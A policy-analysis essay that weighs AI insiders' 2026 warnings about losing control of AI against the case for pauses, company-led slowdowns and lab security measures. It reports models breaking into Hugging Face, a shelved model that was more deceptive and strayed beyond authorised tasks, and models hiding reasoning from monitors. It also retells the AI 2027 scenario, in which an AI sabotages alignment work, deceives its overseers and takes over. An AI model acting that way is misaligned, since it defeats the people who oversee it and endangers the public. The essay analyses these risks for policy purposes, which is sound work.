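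Anthropic went ahead with the offering, and the timing gives the publicity theory some support. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* describes Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro, speaking in favour of a slowdown or temporary pause around the time of the company's first, confidential filing. Coxon then resigned about three weeks before the prospectus was due. But Axios notes that Amodei and others had been giving its reporters similar warnings for years, so a share sale might explain why executives grew louder in 2026 but not why they were worried long before.

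Coxon's warning probably did not help to sell shares either. *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* (Koopman, 2026) describes the company defending its safety record against a former employee. *Blackmail, deception and extinction* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the prospectus devoted 92 pages to risks, including human extinction and AI systems that resist being shut down. Those pages prove little about anyone's motives. Shareholders can sue a company that hides a known danger, so its lawyers list every danger they can think of.

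Sacks also has financial interests. Gizmodo reported in 2025 that Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded, had led a $22 million investment in Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors. Vultron's announcement mentioned his White House job. Investors in AI start-ups tend to gain from light regulation, so if officials ignored everyone with money at stake, they would have to ignore Sacks as well as Amodei.

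### What a costly warning can prove

Scott also told Raw Story that people with families "shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family". He was judging the insiders by their actions, and executives are open to the same criticism. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that Amodei said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. The executives reply that if one company stopped, its rivals would carry on. That is a coherent reason to continue, but someone who did not believe the warnings would give the same reason.

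Coxon passes Scott's test. He left the AI industry altogether, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He also gave up his equity after only four months at Anthropic.

A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person is unlikely to make one. Suppose that 90% of executives who feared a disaster would warn about it, and that 60% of those who did not would warn anyway because it was good for business. Executives who feared a disaster would then be only 1.5 times as likely to warn as those who did not, and an official who started at even odds that an executive was sincere should become 60% sure after hearing a warning. Now suppose that 5% of researchers who feared a disaster would resign and give up their equity in order to warn, against 0.1% of those who did not. The first group would be 50 times as likely to do so, and an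 official who started at even odds should become about 98% sure that the researcher was sincere. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two cases would remain even if they changed a lot.

Coxon's sacrifice brought him publicity. His posts had 169 million views by 13 September, and he appeared on Fox News, where he called for international cooperation. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, described his message as a "pitch" for government regulation. Some people would trade equity for fame or influence, but that would benefit Coxon himself, and the charge is that the alarm benefits the insiders' employers. In his first post, he wrote of both his employers, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He also told Anthropic's future shareholders that the company was gambling with their lives, which anyone who thinks he was secretly helping it would have to explain.

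A financial motive is harder to rule out for employees who stayed, since many presumably own shares, but their statements count against it. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and Berrien quotes Anna Wang, who works on safety there, as denying that anyone had "a viable scientific plan" for containing self-improving AI. A marketing department would want the public to hear that the technology is powerful and that the company can control it, but these employees made only the first claim and denied the second.

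Actions that bind the company are better evidence of executives' motives than essays are. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, without waiting for its rivals, places some burden on the company. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) reports that the founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This weakens the claim that they give warnings simply to enrich themselves, although a founder who plans to give shares to charity still wants them to be worth a lot. The Irish Times' *Will Anthropic’s $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that investors' demands could conflict with the warnings. The founders will be able to resist such demands for now, because the share structure gives public investors almost no control.

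### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's talk about safety has probably done it some harm in Washington, which counts against the view that such talk is simply good business. In its prospectus, the company told investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026) adds that the possible damage goes beyond federal contracts.

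The best-known clash is over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. In the dispute over military use, Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

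In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a designation of Anthropic under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate designation under another law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), says the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

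A company's stance on safety can therefore affect how officials treat it, and one court found that officials had punished Anthropic for speaking. Neither ruling shows that officials punish people for warning about loss of control. Anthropic's dispute with officials was also well under way before the warnings of July and September. In June, Roytburg (2026) had already described Anthropic as blacklisted in an article for Fortune.

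In another dispute that month, officials instead thought Anthropic was too relaxed about a danger. According to Semafor, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after the company brushed off the White House's concern that users could get around the model's guardrails. Semafor also says that most of these conflicts have improved Anthropic's reputation with the engineers it wants to hire. A company that loses government business over a stance may gain from it elsewhere, so such losses are weaker evidence of sincerity than an employee's lost equity.

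### Sincere but possibly wrong

A claim can be both self-serving and true. Sprinkler manufacturers profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. An official who decides to ignore everything Amodei says should look at the other evidence rather than conclude that there is no danger. That evidence includes the attack on Hugging Face, which can be believed without trusting an AI executive because Hugging Face's own staff caught the intruders.

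The more serious doubt is that the insiders are sincere but mistaken. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes an unnamed ranking member, the senior Democrat on a House committee, who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This objection does not depend on anyone lying, so Coxon's lost equity does not answer it.

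How much weight an official should give researchers' sincere alarm depends on how well it tracks real danger. Suppose researchers are twice as likely to become this frightened if the danger is real as if it is not. An official who first put the chance of disaster at 10% should then raise that estimate to about 18%. If researchers would be equally frightened either way, the official should not change the estimate.

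Insiders might be frightening one another. Axios describes a typical Anthropic employee who watches the models improve all day and spends nights and weekends discussing with like-minded friends whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity. So the people who signed the July petition did not all reach their judgements independently. But these employees also have information that nobody else has, because the companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and with early training data months ahead. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the insiders' alarm comes from that information and how much from talking to one another. The Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong conceded that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI, and supported a special committee to study it.

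## The view that the warnings justify a halt or a slower pace

Some politicians and many of the insiders conclude that, if the insiders are sincere and right, AI companies may have to slow down or stop training more capable models for a while. Calls for a pause began before the warnings of 2026. Sanders' office recalls in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that in 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk, who had signed the request, founded a new AI company the same year.

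### Why supporters want governments to step in

The argument starts from the developers' admission that they cannot yet align or monitor much stronger systems. Pachocki says OpenAI's main check, reading the reasoning a model writes down, is getting weaker. The check works only if the company doesn't reward or punish that reasoning during training, since doing so could give the model an incentive to hide bad plans. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and the company has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing anything down. Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to repair the check, but he doubts anyone will soon have a good theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations.

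Supporters also think that time is short, because AI now speeds up its own development. In June 2026 Clark and Favaro of Anthropic wrote that Claude produced more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Fortune (2026) reports their claim that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Progress may not have grown as much as code output, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* records doubts about how close self-improvement is. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) treats Anthropic's case as an old fear with more rational-looking arguments. But the case for slowing down holds even without an eightfold speed-up if models improve faster than people's ability to check them, as Pachocki fears.

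Supporters of this view also argue that no company can slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do, so only an outside penalty can make them all stop. The executives' statements fit a slightly different game. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. People who would slow down if everyone else did, and whose only fear is stopping alone, mainly need proof that their rivals have stopped. If the executives mean what they say, good verification might be nearly enough. If some of them would cheat, an agreement also needs penalties.

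Supporters conclude that governments have to be involved, because a government can bind every company in its territory, permit agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid, and negotiate with other governments. Supporters disagree about what governments should do. Sanders wants a compulsory stop, the July petitioners wanted the means to slow down later, and Amodei and Pachocki want companies to begin slowing down before the law requires it.

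### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon resigned. They introduced it on 23 September. Sanders said that a society racing towards a cliff should not "just ease up on the gas pedal" but "hit the brakes".

The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers advanced AI, which the bill's summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department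 of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it.

Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

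The limit of 10^25 operations is low. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about twice that amount to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Biden's executive order set its main reporting threshold at ten times the limit. The pause would therefore stop almost all work on new general-purpose models at the leading companies, and many efforts to catch up with them. Casar stressed that the pause would not stop all AI. A small model built to read medical scans, for example, would probably fall below the limit.

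The definition of superintelligence is less clear than the number. The summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang responded that "AGI has arrived", referring to artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human or greater ability across most tasks. A prosecutor could have argued that OpenAI's new product was already illegal under that wording. The version Stan describes sets a higher threshold, but the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Existing models can deceive people in tests, so a strict regulator might ban much of what companies now sell.

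The condition for ending the pause is also odd, because it requires setting up a government department but not showing that alignment has been solved. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who disliked regulation could end it quickly by appointing a like-minded secretary and issuing weak rules.

Sanders and Casar want the United States to stop without waiting for China, and to negotiate at the same time. Their bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence through agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Sanders comparing this with Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because Reagan did not disarm before the Soviet Union had agreed to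 do so too. Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged objections, some of them from the industry, to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He said that relying on voluntary commitments, with each company setting its own risk tolerance, "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument against voluntary rules, but it does not answer the objection about China.

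A few current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill and its immediate pause, although the best-known insiders have not asked for one. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these dangers, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

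### The petition's pacing mechanism

The July petitioners wanted the ability to slow the whole AI frontier on purpose. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that society may need "the option to buy time", and that the world does not yet have the technical and governance tools for such a slowdown. According to Notebookcheck, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the petition, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies after it was published. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

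The statement does not include a design for the mechanism. To make it work, companies and governments would need a shared measure of how fast AI research was being automated, and a way to check each company's figures without exposing its trade secrets. They would also have to agree on the level at which everyone slows down, and on who announces that companies have reached it.

Measuring automation is probably the hardest of these jobs. A training run is a distinct event with a countable number of operations, but automated research can consist of thousands of copies of an existing model running small experiments, none of which comes near 10^25 operations. The petitioners targeted automated research because they expect it to cause the sudden acceleration. Sanders' threshold would stop the large training run at the end of the process, but it might miss much of the research that made the run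 so effective.

The petition deals with China by making the effort international from the start. The signatories wrote that each country, like each company, is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they did not ask the United States to go first. This avoids much of the criticism that the Sanders bill attracts, but it delays any slowdown until several governments have built the tools and agreed to use them. If AI research speeds up as quickly as the signatories fear, the tools might be ready too late. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the petition but wanted laboratories to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the US government becomes involved.

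### A slowdown led by the companies

Amodei and Pachocki would let the companies act first. Under Pachocki's proposal, a laboratory would train a stronger system only when it had enough evidence that it could do so safely, and he promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He wants the companies' existing internal policies of this kind, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to become compulsory standards for continuing development. The speed of progress would then depend on how quickly researchers could show that their methods work.

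Amodei's plan relies more on outside evaluators and on an agreed limit to the rate of progress. When nobody knows how to measure safety, such a limit is easier to check than a safety standard, because inspectors can check how much computing power a company uses. But a company that obeys the limit can still build something dangerous later.

Both men want China to slow down too, but neither makes its consent a condition for the first steps. Pachocki would have companies slow down while governments negotiate with China, and Amodei would approach China once the democracies had agreed among themselves. In June, Anthropic was more cautious about a full pause. Quartz (2026) reports that it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development through a coordinated mechanism. heise online's *Skynet scenario* explains the company's concern that, without coordination,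 less careful developers could use the pause to catch up. Whether China would catch up depends on its access to chips and on how easily its companies can copy American work.

Sanders objects to any plan that lets the chief executives of large technology companies "write their own rules". His objection applies mainly to the early stage, when a company would judge for itself whether it had enough evidence to continue. Both plans end in public enforcement, but they depend on companies behaving well until Congress or an international body takes over.

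### What companies have done without being made to

OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its work after its models broke into Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, while a later Axios report said the pause covered only parts of its frontier development. At least part of the pause was short, since OpenAI began training a model well beyond its best public one on 28 August, less than six weeks after it disclosed the break-in.

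OpenAI then dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Three weeks earlier, Pachocki had called its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so alignment evidently does not improve steadily from one model to the next.

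OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned launch cost the company money, so it is better evidence of good faith than a tweet agreeing with Amodei. But OpenAI had already trained the model. The decision shows that a company will sometimes hold back a release for safety reasons, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one would stop training while its rivals continued.

The companies have a poor record on promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office cites commitments by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development", and by Anthropic to pause scaling or delay new models if its safeguards fell behind. Live in the Future's *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause 101 Days After Removing Its Own* reports that Anthropic deleted its binding commitment on 24 February 2026, about three months before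 it called for a coordinated pause mechanism. A critic can read this as hypocrisy before a share sale. It is also what the insiders' own theory predicts, because a promise that binds only one company becomes harder to keep as its rivals speed up. Both readings are reasons to prefer rules that a company cannot remove on its own.

### The leaked memo in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed fictional forecast that includes a government's response to an insider warning. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and refused to sign its exit contract. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any of its human staff. Safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. It does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its network, as if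 it had been using part of its ability to spoil the work. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deceiving people and about AI taking over. The researchers describe this evidence in a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the New York Times in October 2027.

The public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask it to stop using Agent-4 and return to an earlier model. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. Both start from the same evidence and the same American lead, and the committee's vote decides which one follows.

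In the ending where the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain gives Agent-4 some quick extra training. The warning signs disappear, and the committee takes this for success. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. Researchers cut the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, catch the model lying and shut it down. The company goes back to a weaker model and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. To protect the country's lead over China, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power.

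The story is fiction, so it cannot show how likely either vote would be, but it explains well how waiting for proof can go wrong. The committee gets conclusive evidence only if it first acts on inconclusive evidence. If it keeps going, the quick fix destroys the signs that would have justified stopping. A reader commenting on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a post about another of Amodei's essays, noticed a related difficulty. The early models in the scenario are mostly aligned, so a company cannot get evidence of serious misalignment until it has built a seriously misaligned model.

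Even the slowdown is much milder than what Sanders wants, because OpenBrain soon resumes training with a different design and still reaches superintelligence. The leak brings government oversight in both endings but restraint in only one, where the president first finds a way to slow OpenBrain down without giving up the lead.

### Enforcement, chips and the end of a pause

A ban is only useful if inspectors can detect violations. Live in the Future compares the task with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors about 1,300 nuclear facilities for $418 million a year and can look for physical traces of nuclear material. AI has no equivalent system, and a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one answering customers' questions.

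Governments could police the largest training runs fairly well but would struggle to police runs near the legal limit. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip in 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so about 3,000 of them could reach Sanders' limit of 10^25 in 100 days. Thousands of organisations could house that many chips without attracting attention. A run 100 times larger would need about 300,000 chips for the same period and hundreds of megawatts of electricity, which would be very hard to hide. The limit would also become less effective over time, as better methods let developers get more capability from the same number of operations.

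Chips that companies and governments already own make this worse. Export controls can restrict future sales but cannot remove existing stockpiles, and a country with a hidden stockpile could train in secret while others kept their word. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to address this. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked AI chips, verified how they were used, capped the size of training runs and banned some kinds of research. The treaty could postpone superintelligence for decades. It is a serious answer to the stockpile problem, but it requires far more intrusive inspections than anything in the Sanders bill, and no leading government has offered to accept them.

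Another objection is that a pause would end in a burst of progress. Suppose the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year, and chipmakers keep working through a two-year pause. The first run afterwards could be 16 times larger than the last one before it. Without the pause, companies would have built a model four times the size in between, and people could have learned from its failures. The pause would not make the largest model arrive any sooner, so the two years of extra preparation are a real gain, but society would face the new abilities all at once.

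The same objection applies to safety research, because researchers would spend the pause studying older models. Pachocki admits that past advances in alignment and monitoring were closely tied to general advances in AI. For instance, reading a model's reasoning became a useful check only after OpenAI built models that reason at length. He still favours slowing down, presumably because researchers are still far from understanding the models they already have.

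Supporters of a pause could reduce the burst in two ways. They could limit the supply of computing power as well as its use, for example through the moratorium on AI data centres that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed earlier in 2026. They could also lift the pause in stages, raising the permitted size of training runs and testing the models at each stage. Sanders' new department could do this through its charters, although the sponsors' summary sets no limit on the first runs after the pause. A halt that ended this way would become the slower pace that Amodei wants, and it would need much the same inspectors and speed limits.

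## The view that the warnings call for security measures

An official who believes the insiders about the danger, but also believes that China would overtake a slower United States, can still support security measures. These aim to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands while American companies go on training them. People who worry mainly about China have their own reasons to want such measures, so they attract support that a halt or a slowdown cannot.

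### Why security suits people who believe both arguments

The most important thing to guard is the file containing a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. Guarding it keeps the model from terrorists, who might use it to design weapons, and from Chinese companies. Vetting employees serves the same two purposes, because someone with access can take secrets that a hacker could not reach. In classified testing, government specialists use knowledge they cannot publish to learn what a model could do for an enemy or for the American military. Controls on chip exports slow a rival's training without slowing American training.

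None of these measures requires a company to train less, so an official can support them without deciding whether China would ever agree to pause. They also fit the way the government is organised. A theft has a culprit, often a foreign one, and the United States has agencies whose job is to stop spies, but it has no agency whose job is to stop an AI system from escaping its developer.

### Aschenbrenner's memo at OpenAI

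The best-known case for this position came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team. The team was looking for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo about the company's security. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had thought this security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing OpenAI's model weights or its most important methods. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and leaders, who mostly called it helpful. Some weeks later, OpenAI suffered what he described as a major security incident, and he sent the memo to members of the board.

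By his account, the board then pressed the company's leaders about security, and the leaders were angry with him. The personnel department gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had shown to three outside researchers. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

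Most of this rests on Aschenbrenner's word. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Aschenbrenner turned down equity worth close to $1 million rather than sign an exit contract, which is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that OpenAI's security was as bad as he thought.

### "Situational Awareness"

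Aschenbrenner published his full argument that June in a series of essays called "Situational Awareness". The chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, starts from much the same forecast as the July 2026 petition, that AI will automate AI research and progress will then accelerate sharply. If Chinese spies stole the weights of an automated researcher just before this happened, he argued, China could put copies of it to work immediately, and the American lead would vanish even if China had been far behind. Both countries would then hurry through the most dangerous period for fear of each other. He argued that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for making the systems safe, while a lead of one or two months leaves none.

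People who accept this see protecting the lead as a safety measure, because the lead gives researchers time to be careful. For them, the warning and the race argument support the same policy.

He thought methods needed protection even sooner than weights. He estimated that the secrets American companies would discover on the way to artificial general intelligence could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. Export controls, by comparison, raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold. But he thought the secrets could be protected, since probably only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

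Aschenbrenner's list of measures for stopping a determined state includes data centres with no connection to outside networks, military-style guards, research in rooms built for classified work, security clearances, and constant monitoring of staff. He cited an unnamed security expert who believed that China could probably steal the weights even from a company that had run its own crash security programme. The expert thought that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%.

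Aschenbrenner did not deny that such measures would slow the companies down. He argued that if security slows American companies by 10%, the country keeps an advantage from the other 90%, whereas it keeps none if China steals everything. No company will accept the slowdown alone, because its American rivals would overtake it, so every company has to accept it. The insiders of 2026 reason the same way when they ask for a slower pace. An official who accepts this reasoning for security can't consistently tell worried executives to slow down by themselves.

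The essays spread widely. Fortune (2025) mentions President Trump's daughter Ivanka in its account of how they spread, and reports that Aschenbrenner made them the investment thesis of a hedge fund.

### The testimony of April 2026

Two years later, witnesses in Washington could support parts of the argument with court records and company data. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, testified before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party on 16 April 2026. His written statement, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), cites Aschenbrenner's essays as an example of the foresight the government lacked.

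Mahmood's clearest case was Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages of Google's AI secrets in 2022 and 2023, including information about how its AI data centres operate. The evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights is weaker. Mahmood wrote that insiders believe foreign states regularly do so, relying on a 2025 report by Gladstone AI.

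The best-documented copying is done through distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese company MiniMax. Armed guards and isolated data centres cannot prevent this, because the copying developer gets the answers through the product that the company sells. In October 2026, members of both parties proposed a bill that would have the government write guidance on resisting distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

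Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at a Georgetown University centre, testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission two weeks after Mahmood. Lohn's *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) argues that until recently China had only limited reasons to steal American AI. One change was Anthropic's development of Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not put it on general sale. Lohn pointed out that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it can do. Keeping a dangerous model off the market can therefore make it a more attractive target, which is a reason to combine limits on release with better protection.

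Both men suggested compulsory standards. A defence law for 2026 had required the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI, but it set no deadline and applied only to companies with Pentagon contracts. Mahmood proposed that Congress let the Pentagon set minimum standards for all large developers. Lohn also favoured a federal law, but thought the government might be able to act without one. The Transportation Security Administration has issued cybersecurity directives to pipeline and railway operators, and Lohn thought the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, might be able to do the same to AI companies. If he is right, officials could impose some security rules under existing law, whereas a halt on training would probably need a new one.

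Mahmood and Lohn disagreed more about foreign researchers. Mahmood noted that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and warned that the Chinese government can force its citizens to help its spies. Lohn wanted the United States to attract and keep more foreign researchers. Strict vetting could make that harder, and the United States will not keep its lead for long if it drives away a large share of its best researchers, even if it guards its files well.

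Lohn also wanted more money for the office that enforces export controls on chips, because Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. But the administration itself had loosened the controls in late 2025. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, was short of money too. It had 20 to 30 full-time employees and had received $30 million since 2023, while Mahmood counted at least 21 tasks that the administration had given it.

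### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) treats warnings about theft differently from other warnings. According to the bill's official record, Republican Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. It was still in committee in July 2026, when PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed no hearings or amendments.

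The bill would forbid AI companies from punishing employees, former employees or contractors for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The Senate text defines a vulnerability as "any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow" someone, "including a foreign entity", to acquire state-of-the-art AI "by theft or other means". A violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

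To be protected under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who reports a security hole needs a reasonable belief that it could let someone take the technology. An employee who reports a danger from the model itself, where the company has broken no law, needs a reasonable belief that the danger is substantial and specific and that the company has responded badly. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, say that no comparable federal statute imposes the second of these burdens. They fear that an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, to argue that the employee has no protection. The difference favours warnings about security, though the sponsors may not have intended this, since a security hole is also easier to recognise than a flaw in a model's goals.

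Aschenbrenner's memo would closely fit the security definition. The bill would protect him for sending it to a supervisor, and probably for sending it to the board, though a lawyer could dispute whether an outside director is "working for the employer". It would not protect him for showing a planning document to outside researchers. If OpenAI had fired him illegally, he could have sought reinstatement and twice his lost pay, but Gitau and colleagues note that the law on unvested equity is unsettled.

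Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed, before July 2026, that a model might be able to break out of its test environment. The security definition is about people acquiring technology, so a gap that only lets a model out would not obviously count. The engineer might qualify under the other definition by showing that the danger was specific and that managers had dismissed it. Reporting that a thief could get in through the same gap would be a safer way to qualify. Warnings like Pachocki's, that monitoring is becoming less reliable in general, are even harder to fit into these definitions because they concern many possible failures rather than a specific one.

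The bill would protect more safety warnings than current law does. Bullock and Arnold note that California's general whistleblower statute, the most important existing protection for these employees, covers only reports of lawbreaking. But the federal bill would leave out many people whose job is testing models. Gitau and colleagues explain that a researcher at an independent evaluation organisation is often neither an employee nor a contractor of the AI company, so the embedded evaluators Amodei wants might have no protection.

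Bullock and Arnold note that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House in 2025, but Obernolte's 2026 bills treat theft and other dangers more evenly. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), he and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft in June 2026, shortly after a White House order on AI security. That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has no separate whistleblower category for security holes, and it lists both the theft of weights and loss of control as a "critical safety incident". Obernolte followed it in July with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, that bill would require a company to report stolen weights, a model that deceived its developer to get around controls, and any loss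 of control, even if nobody had been harmed. Not everyone in Congress therefore puts security ahead of other dangers, at least when the response is only a duty to report.

### When security is the best choice

An example with invented numbers shows which officials should choose security. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and an official puts its probability at p. Security measures cut that probability by 15% and have drawbacks equal to 1 unit of harm. A halt on training cuts it by 60% and has drawbacks equal to C units, mainly the risk of losing the lead to China. The net benefit is then 15p − 1 for security, 60p − C for a halt, and zero for inaction.

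Security beats inaction when p is above about 6.7%. A halt beats security when 45p exceeds C − 1, so p must be above about 9% if C is 5 and above about 64% if C is 30.

| Official's estimate of p | Value of security | Value of a halt if C is 5 | Value of a halt if C is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.25 | −2 | −27 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1 | −24 |
| 70% | 9.5 | 37 | 12 |

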